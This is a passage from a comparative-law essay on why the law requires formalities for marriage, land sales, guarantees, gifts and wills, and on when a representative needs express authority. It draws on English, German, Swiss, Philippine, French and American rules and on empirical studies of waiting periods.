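A couple who marry in their kitchen, without notice or a registrar, can end up worse off than a couple whose marriage is void. After a void marriage, either partner can still ask a court for a financial settlement, as in a divorce. The Law Commission uses the term "non-qualifying ceremony" for one that falls too far outside the rules to create even a void marriage, so neither partner can ask for that settlement.

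People can lack a legally valid marriage without knowing it. The Ministry of Justice's *Tying the Knot* (2026), an assessment of planned reforms, cites a 2014 survey of 50 Muslim women in Britain. Forty-one had only a religious marriage, and 23 of those women did not know they lacked a wife's legal rights. The sample is small and may not be typical. But a woman who learns that she lacks these rights only when the relationship ends, after years of looking after the children, has lost far more than the gazumped buyer who wasted £600 on a property survey.

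### Germany's rule of presence

Section 1311 of the German Civil Code requires both partners to declare in person, and in each other's presence, that they want to marry. They can't attach a condition or a time limit. The nurse in Leipzig therefore can't send her sister to make the declaration for her, and she can't declare that she will marry her boyfriend only if she gets the job in Munich.

German law doesn't let people marry on a condition, such as one of them getting a job, because a tax office or a hospital needs to know whether two people are married without first finding out whether the condition was met. It also bans conditions on land transfers, for a similar reason.

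Being in the same room lets the registrar ask each partner directly whether they want to marry and see how they answer. Over video, someone off camera may be pressuring one of them, as with Alberta's video calls for guarantors. In 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to recognise the marriage of a couple who had made their vows by video from Germany to an official in Utah. German rules on form applied because the couple were in Germany when they spoke.

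Germany doesn't set a fixed waiting period, and it abolished the public announcement of weddings in 1998. The couple can marry as soon as the registrar has checked their documents and found no obstacle. If they break the rule on presence or conditions, a court can annul the marriage, but normally not once they have lived together as spouses for five years. This resembles cure by performance, though it takes much longer than a single payment.

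### American licences and marriage without a wedding

An American couple typically applies to a county office for a licence and then holds a ceremony. Las Vegas has no waiting period, New York's is 24 hours, and Texas makes most couples wait three days.

Texas also lets people marry without a licence or a wedding. This is called common-law or informal marriage, and about ten American jurisdictions still recognise it. In Texas, a couple must agree to be married, live together there as spouses, and present themselves to others as married. Fuller's idea of natural formality helps explain why this can work. If a couple have shared a home for ten years and told their neighbours, employers and bank that they are married, they have had time to think about the commitment and have left plenty of evidence of it.

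The evidence is much weaker if they lived together for 18 months and called each other "my wife" and "my husband" only at parties. After one of them dies, a court may have to decide whether they had agreed to marry or were only living together, and the only person left who knows may stand to inherit. A licence and a ceremony prevent most such disputes. A couple in an informal marriage still need an ordinary divorce to end it.

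### Strict checks and freer weddings

In 2022 the Law Commission recommended keeping the 28-day wait and strengthening the checks before a wedding, while dropping most of the rules about where it takes place and what people say. It reasoned that officials are most likely to discover at the notice stage that someone is being forced to marry, lacks capacity or is already married. If they check well then, the ceremony needs little regulation.

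Couples could give their first notice online, in any district. Each partner would still have to attend a separate interview in person, at least five days before receiving the schedule. The notice would appear online, unless publishing it put someone at risk, for example from a violent former partner. A daughter who feared that someone was trying to marry her confused father could record a warning before anyone gave notice.

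After that, the couple could marry on a beach or at home, if the officiant thought the place safe and dignified. They would have to express their consent in front of each other, the officiant and two witnesses, and sign the schedule. In a religious wedding, they could express consent through actions, such as a Sikh couple walking together around the holy scriptures. An officiant's mistake would not normally make the marriage invalid.

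Separating the checks from the celebration makes sense. A bride whose family is forcing her to marry is unlikely to say so in front of 150 guests, many of them relatives. She has a better chance of saying so in private a few weeks earlier, when the wedding is easier to call off.

The government announced in October 2025 that it would reform weddings law along these lines, and consulted the public from July to September 2026. The reform would also let humanist organisations and independent celebrants conduct legal weddings. Sandberg (2026) reports in *Law Society Supports Recognition of Independent Celebrants* that the professional body for solicitors is broadly in favour. Under the plans in the Ministry of Justice's *Equality Impact Assessment*, couples would submit their documents before the interview, leaving registrars more time to look for signs of pressure. The ministry intends to legislate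 when parliamentary time allows, so for now the nurse has to follow the existing rules.

Some politicians think the wait is too long. In a Commons debate in March 2026, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Scottish MP David Mundell said one council in his constituency could complete all its checks within five days. He asked why every couple must wait 28 days when the Home Office can already delay suspicious marriages for 70 days. He also suggested that people can now get divorced within days, but in England and Wales a divorce takes at least 26 weeks.

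His question would be stronger if the wait existed only to catch sham marriages, but the wait also gives relatives time to raise concerns and couples time to reconsider. It is little burden for couples who have booked a venue a year ahead, but a bigger one for a soldier who learns on Monday that she will be posted abroad on Friday. Her case is a stronger reason to make urgent exceptions easier to get than to shorten the wait for everyone.

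### Do hurdles make people think again?

Gretna Green, a village just across the Scottish border, became famous for weddings because of an English law. An Act of 1753 required weddings in England and Wales to take place in church after a public announcement, with parental consent for people under 21. In Scotland, a couple could still marry by declaring their intention in front of witnesses. Young couples therefore travelled north to Gretna Green, where the village blacksmith married them over his anvil. From 1856, the law required 21 days' residence in Scotland before the wedding. If weddings in England fell after 1753, part of the fall came from couples who married in Scotland, not from couples who changed their minds.

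The same problem arises with the blood tests that many American states once required for a marriage licence. The tests mostly looked for syphilis or rubella, and were nearly useless by the 1970s. In 1976, about 116,000 premarital tests in New York City found only 39 new cases of syphilis. *Changing the Price of Marriage* (Buckles, Guldi and Price, 2009) used the repeal of these rules to estimate how many people the tests had deterred. Of the 34 jurisdictions that required a test in 1980, 31 had dropped it by 2006. Because they did so in different years, the economists could compare changes in each state with those elsewhere at the same time.

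They found that a test requirement reduced the number of marriage licences a state issued by 5.7%. Records of where couples lived suggest that about half of the reduction came from couples marrying in another state, and the rest from couples not marrying.

This is a large effect for a minor requirement. Clinics in Mississippi and Washington, DC, charged $26 and $40 per couple, though a doctor could charge up to $200, and results took three to five days. Some of the couples who gave up may have decided to marry on impulse and then changed their minds. Others may have disliked needles, been short of money or feared what the test would reveal. Among first-time mothers without a high-school diploma, the tests reduced the share who were married by 3.5%, while the effect for all first-time mothers was too small to distinguish from zero. That suggests cost and inconvenience mattered, because there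 is no obvious reason why only less educated women would have second thoughts. The study doesn't show whether the marriages that never happened would have been happy.

### A wedding before midnight

Waiting periods make more sense if hasty marriages tend to be mistakes. A change to the American draft rules in 1965 offered a rare chance to test this. During the Vietnam War, the army called up single men before married men without children. At 5 pm Eastern time on 26 August, President Johnson signed an order ending this advantage for men who married after midnight.

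Bailey, Beam and Wentz, in *Does younger age at marriage affect divorce?* (2021), examined almost two million marriage records from 16 states. That day, 356% more men aged 18 to 26 married than normal, and 688% more 19-year-olds. Hundreds of people travelled from California to Las Vegas and Carson City. In two places that reporters visited, justices of the peace performed 171 weddings, 112 of them after 10 pm. One new husband admitted to a reporter that he wasn't ready to get married.

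The economists used the 1980 census to check whether such marriages lasted. Men who had married between July and September 1965 were 1.3 percentage points less likely to have divorced than expected from marriages in 1964 and the rest of 1965, and women were 1.5 points less likely. About 29% of the men and 35% of the women in the wider sample had divorced.

The census recorded only the quarter in which people married, so the study couldn't follow the midnight couples separately. The economists estimated that the draft caused only 11% of that quarter's marriages, and many of those took place in the weeks before the order. Even so, a large increase in divorce among these couples should have been visible. If they had been 10 percentage points more likely to divorce, the quarter's divorce rate would have risen by about 1.1 points, but it fell.

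The men may also have differed from other husbands in ways that made divorce less likely. Bailey and colleagues checked two possibilities and found that these men were no less likely to have served in Vietnam, and no more likely to have finished college, than men who married a year earlier.

The deadline may have hurried the wedding more than the choice of partner. A 20-year-old who had been seeing his girlfriend for two years could decide in an afternoon to marry her and still know her well. Staying married is also an imperfect measure of a good decision, since some unhappy couples never divorce. The study is good evidence against assuming that a rushed marriage will fail, but it is weaker evidence about people who marry someone they met last week.

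### Waiting to divorce

South Korea offers better evidence about second thoughts, although it concerns divorce. Couples who agreed to divorce could once finish the process within a day of filing. In March 2005 the family court in Seoul introduced a one-week wait, which it extended to three weeks in 2006. By May 2008, 46 of the country's 54 courts had adopted a waiting period. A national law then set the wait at three months for couples with minor children and one month for others.

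*The Impact of a Mandatory Cooling-off Period on Divorce* (Lee, 2013) compared courts that adopted the cooling-off period at different times. Divorces fell significantly, but divorce filings did not. An earlier draft, *Projection Bias in Divorce* (Lee, 2010), puts the fall in divorces at about 4.7%.

Counting both filings and divorces helps separate couples who were deterred from filing from those who filed but did not go through with the divorce, which the blood-test study could not do. About as many couples filed, but fewer finished the process, so the prospect of waiting does not seem to have put couples off filing. Lee thinks the most likely reason fewer finished is projection bias, the tendency to assume that current feelings will last. A couple who file after a terrible weekend may feel differently three weeks later. In the draft, the waiting period also had a large effect in summer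 and none in winter. Lee takes this as a sign that some divorces are impulsive.

That explanation is plausible, but the figures don't prove it. Filings rose slightly just before courts introduced the wait, so at least some couples wanted to avoid it. Others may have filed without realising how tedious coming back would be. Many courts also offered free counselling and shortened the wait for couples who took it, so counselling may have saved some marriages that the wait alone would not have.

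The draft reports a much larger fall in divorces, of about 20%, after the national law extended the wait to as much as three months. Some of the missing divorces may only have been delayed, because the data end about six months after the law took effect, and parents who filed in the first month could not have divorced until the fourth.

China introduced a similar rule in January 2021. After a couple apply to register a divorce, either of them can withdraw the application within 30 days. If neither does, both must return in person during the next 30 days to collect the certificate, or the application lapses. China has no waiting period for marriage.

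According to official figures, registered divorces fell from about 3.7 million in 2020 to 2.1 million in 2021, while court divorces, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from about 600,000 to 700,000. The fall is much larger than the one in the Korean courts but harder to interpret. Some couples had hurried to divorce before the rule took effect, which raised the 2020 figure and lowered the 2021 figure. The rule also lets either spouse block the divorce by not returning for the certificate, so the number of divorces can fall even when the other spouse hasn't had second thoughts.

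## Do irreversibility, magnitude, rarity and one-sidedness explain the pattern?

Irreversibility alone doesn't explain which acts need a form. Marrying requires an official and a ceremony even though a couple can later divorce, while someone can give away €10,000 in cash without any form and will rarely be able to get it back.

The four criteria are an inference from the rules. No code states that an act needs a form because it is hard to undo, large, rare or one-sided. A fair test therefore has to include rules that the criteria predict badly.

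### Scoring six acts

Each criterion can run from 0 to 2:

- Irreversibility is 0 if the person can cheaply undo the act or make good the loss, 1 if undoing it takes months or costs a substantial sum, and 2 if she normally can't undo it at all.
- Magnitude is 0 for less than a week's pay, 2 for more than a year's pay or a change of legal status, and 1 for anything in between.
- Rarity is 0 for something she does at least monthly, 1 for something she does every few years, and 2 for something she does a few times in her life at most.
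- One-sidedness is 0 if each side gets something of similar value, 1 if one side gets clearly less, and 2 if one side gets nothing.

The irreversibility score has to measure how hard the act would be to undo if it took effect without any form. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, since an oral contract for land is easy to escape only because the law makes it void.

The table applies this scale to the nurse in Leipzig. The scores are judgements, and another scorer might change several of them by a point.

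| Act | Irreversibility | Magnitude | Rarity | One-sidedness | Total | Form in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying the week's groceries | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Buying a €250,000 flat | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Notarial act and registration |
| Guaranteeing a €50,000 loan | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Signed writing |
| Promising a gift of €10,000 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Notarial act |
| Handing over €10,000 as a gift | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 | None |
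| Marrying | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 | Both partners in person before a registrar |

The totals do little more than separate groceries from everything else. The guarantee has the highest total but needs only a signature, while the flat and the marriage have lower totals and need an official. Swiss law requires a notary for a guarantee of this size but only a signature for a promise to give money, which is the reverse of the German rule. The acts have much the same features in both countries, so the criteria at most help to explain why an act needs a form, and can't settle how strict that form should be.

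The two gifts are a bigger problem. Their scores are identical, and only the promise needs a notary.

### Pairs of rules that differ in one feature

Land sales, guarantees, marriages and gifts differ from one another in many ways at once. A closer test is possible where the law sets different form requirements within a single kind of transaction.

Leases test the irreversibility criterion because longer leases bind people for longer. England requires a deed for most leases of more than three years, and Germany has a similar threshold at one year. Jacoby (2025) explains in *Mietvertrag und Schriftform* that if a longer lease in Germany lacks the required form, it remains valid but loses its fixed term, so either side can normally give notice to end it after the first year. The law removes only the long commitment, as the irreversibility criterion would predict.

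But the people who drafted the German rule required writing for a different reason, so that the buyer of a let building could see the lease terms before paying. The buyer takes over the leases, and a long lease can be a heavier burden than a charge in the land register. LG Traunstein's *Schriftformerfordernis bei Mietverhältnis mit Laufzeit von mehr als einem Jahr* (2024), which concerns a ten-year lease, still treats this as the rule's main purpose, although Germany's Federal Court of Justice has added warning and proof as further purposes.

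Germany's form rule for leases makes more sense if its main purpose is to inform later buyers of the property rather than to give a warning. Janal points out in *Gewerberaummietvertrag in Textform* that a German landlord can hardly ever end an open-ended lease of a home, so that lease most deserves a warning, yet it needs no form. Since January 2025, commercial leases of more than a year have needed only readable text, such as an email, instead of signatures. An email gives a later buyer something to read but does little to slow down the person writing it.

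The Swiss threshold for guarantees is a clearer test of magnitude. A guarantee of 1,900 francs and one of 2,100 francs differ in little but size, yet only the second needs a notary. Parliament plainly meant size to matter, since it also stopped people from splitting a large guarantee into small ones. But the threshold is the same for everyone, regardless of what the guarantor can afford.

Rarity has less support. German merchants can give guarantees by telephone, which fits the idea that experience makes form unnecessary. But a merchant who guarantees a customer's debt usually hopes to keep the customer, so the promise is also less one-sided than the nurse's. Swiss law exempts companies but not individual traders, however many guarantees they have given. German merchants, like everyone else, need a notary to promise a gift.

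One-sidedness explains the pattern best, because the giver and the recipient can be compared within a single contract. In Austria, a promise of a gift without a handover needs a notarial deed. The case summary OGH (1994), from the country's Supreme Court, includes a 2005 ruling that the recipient's acceptance doesn't need one, because the recipient doesn't need protection from haste. The sum and the occasion are the same for both people, but only the giver's promise needs the form.

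Swiss courts also look at who benefits when they decide whether a promise is a guarantee. In ARGVP (1990), a cantonal court held that when private individuals agree on security for a debt and the type of agreement is in doubt, the agreement should count as a guarantee, because they need more protection. The person who made the promise in that case received no payment for it. The classification matters because a guarantee normally needs a notary, while a person can take on someone else's debt as their own without any form. *Sicherungsversprechen und Vertrauensprinzip* (2004) reports that the Swiss Federal Court called this difference an incoherence in the legal system.

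English law has a similar problem, which New Zealand inherited. The New Zealand Law Commission describes a husband whose wife is in a shop with no money on her. If he tells the shopkeeper "I will be responsible for paying you", he is bound. If he says he will make sure that his wife pays, he has given a guarantee, and the shopkeeper can't enforce it without signed writing. Both promises get the same four scores, and few husbands would notice the difference between them.

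### Acts that don't fit

Expensive share purchases are the clearest case that magnitude fails to explain. Suppose a nurse telephones her broker and orders $60,000 of shares. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Nebraska Uniform Commercial Code 8-113*, her order needs no signed writing. American law once had a special writing rule for securities. According to the official comment, reproduced by LegalFix (1997), the rule no longer suited a business that communicates electronically, and the obstacles it created outweighed its value in filtering out false claims.

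Shares traded on a stock exchange are only a partial exception to the criteria. The sum is large, but the nurse can sell them a minute later at about the same price, and the broker keeps a record. Shares in a family company are a clearer exception. Their owner may sell them only once in her life, when they are most of her wealth and she has no way to buy them back, yet the same section lets her do it by telephone. A New Zealand judge, quoted by the New Zealand Law Commission, thought some people might find it ironic that an oral contract can transfer shares worth millions in a company that owns land but can't transfer a $55,000 plot. German law fits the criteria better because it requires a notary for the sale of shares in a private limited company but not for shares on the stock exchange.

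Irreversibility is a poor explanation for why land sales need legal form. If the nurse in Leipzig regrets buying the flat and resells it at the same price, she loses roughly 5% to 8.5% in tax and fees. If she regrets handing over €10,000, she normally loses all of it. Land stands out because a sale affects people who had no part in it, such as later buyers, lenders and neighbours. Marriage also affects outsiders, since it changes who inherits and who owes tax.

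A will seems to break the pattern. In England it must be in writing, and the person making it must sign in front of two witnesses, or confirm an earlier signature in front of them. Yet the Law Commission's *Modernising Wills Law* (2025) lists revocability as one of a will's key characteristics. A woman who signs a will on Monday can revoke it by tearing it up on Tuesday, and she gives up nothing in the meantime.

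A person can change her will until she dies, which is when it takes effect. Its irreversibility score is therefore 0 during her life and 2 after her death. Hirsch thinks wills need both writing and witnesses because by then she can't testify. Four American jurisdictions let people have a court confirm a will during their lifetime. Hirsch thinks this makes the usual formalities unnecessary, because the person who made the will is there to explain it.

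The consequences of a will, a guarantee or a promised gift come some time after the decision. That delay is also the main difference between the two gifts in the table, since someone handing over cash notices the loss immediately. Delay therefore explains something the four criteria miss, and it gives two separate reasons for requiring legal form: the person doesn't feel the consequences when deciding, and the evidence may be gone by the time anyone needs it.

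These cases also involve pressure from people close by. The Law Commission says that undue influence over people making wills often happens in private and comes from someone close to them. In a Swiss case from the 1930s, reported in Omnilex's *Suretyship invalid without stated liability amount*, a father said he had signed a promise to pay only because his son was in trouble, and claimed that the creditor had threatened the son with a criminal complaint by shareholders. But pressure predicts the rules less well than delay does, because a nephew can also talk his aunt into handing over cash, and the law requires no form for that.

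### Do the criteria add up?

The law does not add up these criteria and require a form once the total is high enough. A German who promises to give a friend €20 needs a notary to make the promise binding, and an English guarantee of £5 needs a signed note. Selling a strip of garden worth £50 requires the same written contract as selling a country house. But the nurse can give away her life savings in cash without a form, and buying a piano doesn't require one either, though most people rarely do it.

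The rules fit better if two separate kinds of transaction need legal form. The first is a one-sided promise where the promisor gives up nothing until later. This covers guarantees, promised gifts and, more loosely, wills, even when the sums are tiny. The second is an exchange that affects outsiders for years, such as a land sale, a long lease or a marriage. One-sidedness matters only for the first kind, where it is enough when combined with delay.

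Magnitude and rarity therefore have a smaller role. They help explain why requiring a form is worth the trouble for a whole category, since most land is expensive and most people seldom buy it. They can also explain distinctions within a category, as in the Swiss rule on guarantees. Lawmakers usually regulate by category because a clerk can tell at once whether a contract concerns land, but not whether £50,000 is a lot to the buyer.

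Even this version doesn't explain the husband's oral promise in the shop, or why Americans need a signed writing for a $600 sofa. Its fit with the other rules may also be a coincidence, because with eight possible features and about as many acts, some combination will match almost any set of rules. The two routes would be more credible if they also predicted rules that weren't used to derive them.

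### Other explanations

Some of the pattern may be left over from a time when courts were weaker. Patrick Atiyah, a historian of English contract law, suggested that the *Statute of Frauds (1677)* covered some contracts because the law of future promises was still undeveloped, in an economy where people mostly traded on the spot. His explanation fits the statute's rules for agreements lasting more than a year and for goods that nobody had yet delivered or paid for. It fits the continental codes less well. Germany and Switzerland already had developed contract law when the German code took effect in 1900 and Switzerland passed its Code of Obligations in 1911, yet both chose to require legal form for land, guarantees and gifts.

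History better explains why rules survive. When England's Law Commission reviewed the writing rule for land in 1987, it found the arguments for abolishing the rule persuasive. But according to New Zealand's Law Commission, the English commission reported that abolition had "absolutely no support", and some of the people it consulted called the idea irresponsible.

The state also has its own reasons for wanting a document. German notaries must report land sales to the tax office, and the registry normally won't enter a buyer until that office clears the sale. Tax could therefore help keep the land rules in place. But tax can't explain the rest of the pattern, because a guarantee normally creates no tax and appears in no public register, while a large cash gift may be taxable and needs no form.

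Notaries earn fees when the law requires their services, so their influence might explain why some countries demand a notary where others accept a signature. It can't explain the signature rules, since nobody earns a fee when an English guarantor signs a letter. The Swiss code, as translated at droit-bilingue.ch, lets the government cap the fee for notarising a guarantee. Lawmakers were evidently worried about high fees, but this doesn't show how much notaries influenced the notarisation requirement.

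Moral views about family and market may matter too, as Baron argues about gifts. Mark Glover, an American law professor, similarly argues that the formalities for wills help to keep property in the family, because they make it harder to make a valid will, and a spouse and blood relatives inherit when there isn't one. Glover points out that making a will is laborious, while tearing one up is enough to revoke it.

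Hirsch rejects this. American lawmakers have been removing formalities from wills, which would be strange if their aim were obstruction. Fuller had already noticed that the law generally makes it easier to give up a right than to create one. Destroying a will can mean only one thing, but making one takes words because the possible gifts are endless. Hirsch also objects that obstacles would mainly stop poorer people, who can't pay a lawyer to get them past the formalities. That is a good reason to dislike such a policy, but it doesn't prove that no lawmaker ever intended it.

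### What evidence would tell them apart?

The explanations lead to different predictions about which forms last and what happens after a repeal. If forms make people think, more people should regret their promises after a repeal. If forms only made up for bad courts, repeal should change very little now that the parties can testify. If tax is the reason for a form, the form should lose its defenders once the tax is abolished. If notaries' influence is the reason, the form should last longest where notaries are best organised, regardless of the risk to their clients.

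In 1983, the Canadian province of Manitoba repealed the entire Statute of Frauds, including the writing rule for land. Its law reform commission had predicted an "onslaught of litigation". By 1997, the New Zealand Law Commission had made enquiries and heard of no problems. It also found no apparent ill effect in the parts of Australia that had dropped the writing rule for guarantees.

In Manitoba, custom seems to have taken over from the statute. In 1989 its Court of Appeal refused to enforce an alleged oral sale of land because both sides had expected a written contract. This suggests that people don't need a statute to know that buying land is serious. It is weaker evidence about guarantees, where there may be no such custom. A lack of reported problems is also weak evidence that people act cautiously, because a mother who pays her son's debt after a casual promise may never appear in a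 court report.

The New Zealand Law Commission noted that the argument that writing stops rash deals came without empirical evidence. The studies of waiting periods for divorce show how researchers could get some. They could compare guarantors' losses in places that changed their rules at different times, or count how many German buyers withdraw between receiving the draft contract and the notary appointment. Germany's new rule for commercial leases allows another test. If signatures made tenants cautious, those who agree to leases by email should try to get out of them more often.

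New Zealand's commission thought the case for repeal was strong enough without such studies, but Parliament kept the writing rules for both land and guarantees in the Property Law Act 2007.

### What strict form costs

Lord Mansfield made his complaint about honest wills in *Windham v Chetwynd* (1757). The 1677 statute required at least three witnesses for a will of land. Mansfield believed that Parliament had never meant to stop people from leaving land by will, and had expected that everyone would soon know the rule and could easily follow it. But wills had kept failing under the rule for eighty years.

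The same thing happens to contracts. In one New Zealand case, a company's barrister read out the terms of a land deal to a room of borough councillors. The council noted them down, read them back, passed a resolution and confirmed them in a letter, which the barrister acknowledged. The council still couldn't hold the company to the deal, because the barrister had no authority to sign for it. In another, a secretary read a buyer a letter confirming the sale of a warehouse, but the letter had never been typed. The buyer moved in, paid for improvements and gave up its old premises, and the seller backed out.

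Form requirements can also reward people who simply want a better price. Jacoby reports that parties who have grown unhappy with a German lease often question its form to get better terms, and Janal says that the rule has in practice become a right to change one's mind. Later changes generally need the same form as the lease, so there are more places to find a defect. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice held that a public company's lease did not meet the form requirement unless every member of its management board signed, or a signature showed that the signer was also acting for the others. A notary would catch such a mistake, but leases don't have to be notarized.

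### Must a form be proportionate?

German constitutional law generally requires a restriction on freedom to serve a legitimate aim, be capable of achieving it, go no further than necessary, and not impose a burden out of proportion to the benefit. Müller's *Formnichtigkeit am Maßstab der Verhältnismäßigkeit* applies this proportionality test to legal form. Every form requirement limits people's freedom to make contracts as they like, so voiding a contract for lack of form should have to pass the test.

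Müller accepts that the German form rules generally pass this test. The problem is that a court may void a particular contract even though the purpose of the form doesn't require it. Müller would make an exception only if objective facts show that voiding the contract is disproportionate. If the answer depends on a judge's sense of fairness, the contract should stay void.

Most German courts and scholars reject even this. They reply that the purposes of a form are the legislature's motives, not conditions in the rule. If judges had to ask in every case whether a buyer had thought the purchase over, each missing signature would lead to a lawsuit, and the form would no longer provide certainty. Some add that strictness teaches people to use the form next time.

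Austria takes a middle course. Its Supreme Court examines the purpose of a form whenever it is unclear how far the rule extends, as the OGH summary shows. Judges can do this without asking what anyone was thinking. In a 2015 case about notice to end a job, the court stressed that the recipient must physically receive the signed letter. In 2020 it accepted a scanned letter sent by email as notice that a contract would not be renewed, because the written form there was mainly meant to create certainty.

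The Law Commission would go further for wills in England and Wales. It recommends letting courts uphold a will that lacks the proper form, based on any record the person made, including a video or an electronic document. The court would have to be satisfied that the record shows the person's genuine wishes and that these had not changed by the time of death. The Law Commission expects some more uncertainty but says that similar powers in Canada, Australia and New Zealand have not caused a disproportionate rise in litigation. In May 2025, ministers promised to consider the report in detail (*Government response to the Law Commission report Making a Will*, 2025).

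Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, proposed a broader version of the idea in 1827. Hirsch recounts that Bentham wanted a missing form to make courts suspicious of a contract or will, without making it void. For most contracts this gives up too much certainty, because parties who forgot to sign can usually still do so if they both want the deal. The argument for leniency is much stronger for wills, because a person who has died can't correct the mistake.

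## When does a person acting for another need express authority?

Most of the rules so far concern people who act for themselves. When someone else acts for them, it also matters what a general instruction such as "look after my affairs" covers. Several legal systems list acts that a representative may do only with express authority, meaning permission that names the kind of act. This is the part of the law of form closest to the situation of an AI agent, which also gets a broad instruction and has to work out what it allows.

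Suppose a widow in Manila goes abroad for a year, authorizes her nephew to manage everything she owns, and states in writing that his power has no limits. Under the Philippine Civil Code, this authority still covers only "acts of administration". The nephew can pay for repairs and let her flat for up to a year. He can also collect the rent, because receiving payments is ordinary administration, according to the law firm Alburo Alburo and Associates Law Offices. But he needs express authority to sell the flat, let it for two years, give away her savings or guarantee a friend's debt.

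### Four lists compared

France has the shortest rule. According to Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1988 of the French Civil Code*, a general mandate covers only administration, and a representative needs an express mandate to sell, mortgage or otherwise act as an owner. Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023) shows the same wording in the original code of 1804. A newer provision, translated in Petroff Law Firm's *Article 1155 of the French Civil Code*, applies a similar limit to representatives in general.

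The table shows when a representative with only general authority needs express permission. The Swiss code, translated at droit-bilingue.ch, lists a handful of acts, and the Philippine code lists 15 items. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act, a 2006 American model law reproduced by the Alaska Bar Association, has a quite different list.

| Act | Switzerland | France | Philippines | US model law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
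| Selling or mortgaging land | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making a gift | Yes | Yes | Yes, except some customary gifts | Yes |
| Giving a guarantee | Yes, under a separate article | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| Settling a legal claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changing who receives a pension or insurance payout | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Yes |
| Passing the authority on to someone else | Usually, under a separate article | No | No | Yes |

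Only gifts need express authority in all four. Land and guarantees each do in three.

The American model law probably doesn't require express authority to sell land because of cases where the owner has become ill. Many people sign a power of attorney so that a relative can then take over without a court having to appoint a guardian. A requirement to ask first works well only while the person can still answer. Suppose a father has dementia and his daughter must sell his house to pay for a care home. If the general authority he gave her didn't cover the sale, he could no longer sign a new power of attorney that did.

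The American list concentrates on acts that affect who gets the family's money. According to the official comment, these acts put a person's property and plans for inheritance at risk. For example, a son might make himself the beneficiary of his mother's $200,000 life insurance policy. This costs her nothing while she lives, so she may never notice, and by the time his sister finds out, their mother can't say whether she agreed. The Maine Legislature's *LD 1404* quotes a survey of mostly specialist lawyers, which drew 371 replies from 44 jurisdictions. More than 70% agreed that authority to make gifts should be express.

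The Philippine list fits the criterion of one-sidedness well, since it includes gifts, guarantees, cancelling a debt for nothing and committing the owner to unpaid work. Size matters less, because no item has a minimum amount. The nephew needs express authority to sell even a tiny plot of land, while a manager with general authority can buy expensive stock for a shop if that is part of its ordinary business. As an exception, a representative may make customary gifts to charity, or to employees of a business they manage, without express authority.

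The continental lists also include settling a claim. A settlement isn't a gift, since each side usually gives something up, but it is hard to undo, and an outsider can't easily tell whether the amount was fair. If the widow has a claim worth 500,000 pesos and her nephew settles it for 200,000, he may have saved her years in court or lost her 300,000 pesos.

Express authority for one act often doesn't cover a related one. In France and the Philippines, permission to settle a dispute doesn't include permission to send it to arbitration. A representative can see a settlement's terms before agreeing to them, but an arbitrator may decide anything within the dispute. In the Philippines, authority to sell land also doesn't include authority to mortgage it, or vice versa.

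### Emergencies and approval afterwards

If a typhoon tears the roof off the widow's house, her nephew may borrow money for repairs without express authority, because Philippine law makes an exception for borrowing that is urgent and indispensable to preserve the property.

Swiss law has a more general rule. According to the text at droit-bilingue.ch, representatives may depart from their instructions only if they can't get permission in time and can safely assume it would have been given. Someone told to use only one particular plumber can therefore call another when a pipe bursts and the owner is on a long flight, but has to ask if the owner is reachable by telephone. A representative who wrongly departs from instructions must make good any resulting loss.

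An owner can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. Under the Swiss Code of Obligations, the other party can give the owner a reasonable time to decide, and is no longer bound if the owner does not approve within that time. If the owner refuses, the representative may have to compensate the other party.

Ratification is convenient, but it favours the owner. If a representative sells shares in a family business without authority, the owner can approve the sale if the shares then fall in value and refuse if they rise. The deadline limits this advantage but does not remove it.

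Philippine law is stricter about land. Inquirer Business' *On transacting with agents and other authorized persons* explains that a sale of land by a representative without written authority is void. If a representative lacks express authority for another act on the list, the contract is normally only unenforceable, so the owner can still ratify it.

Outsiders can generally rely on the authority as written. If the widow's paper authorises her nephew to sell the flat and she tells him privately not to accept less than 5 million pesos, a buyer who saw only the paper can hold her to a sale at 4 million. She then has a claim against her nephew for ignoring her limit.

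### Gifts that the owner can't authorise in advance

In England and Wales, even express authority may not be enough to make a gift on another person's behalf. A person can sign a lasting power of attorney, which lets someone else, the attorney, manage their money if they lose the mental capacity to do so. The attorney is often a relative and needn't be a lawyer.

Section 12 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows the attorney to make only two kinds of gift: presents to relatives or friends on customary occasions such as birthdays and weddings, and donations to charities that the person supported or might have supported. The value must be reasonable given the size of the person's estate and the other circumstances. The Act's official commentary describes these as modest gifts and notes that a court can authorise larger ones.

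Suppose a woman of 85 has £300,000 in savings. Her daughter, who is her attorney, can probably give each grandchild £100 at Christmas, but would need the court's approval to give one of them £20,000 towards a house. There is no fixed limit between these two amounts. The Office of the Public Guardian's *Giving gifts (web version)*, official guidance updated in February 2026, tells attorneys to consider what care the person may need in future and whether the person made similar gifts before. Selling the person's property below market value also needs the court's approval, which stops an attorney from disguising a gift as a sale.

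The mother can narrow these powers in the document but can't widen them. A judge confirmed in 2019 that she can't instruct her attorney to make gifts beyond the statutory limits. She can only record a preference, which the attorney must consider alongside the mother's needs. If she still has the capacity to make a large gift, she should normally make it herself, because telling her daughter to do it doesn't extend the daughter's authority.

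This restricts her freedom. A woman who decides at 70 that her niece should receive £5,000 every year can't be sure that the payments will continue after she becomes ill. But at 70 she doesn't know how much her care will cost at 90, and the person making the gifts on her behalf may also be the one receiving them. The American model law is more permissive. It sets a default limit on gifts to each recipient, which the owner can raise or lower.

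France also treats gifts more strictly than sales. A person can sign a mandate in advance naming a representative to act for them if they can no longer manage their affairs. According to Petroff Law Firm's *Article 490 of the French Civil Code*, even a mandate in general terms covers many sales and other acts of ownership, but the representative needs a judge's permission for any gift.

### Does the authority need the same form as the act?

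If selling land needs signed writing, it seems natural that permission to sell it should need signed writing too. Legal systems disagree about this.

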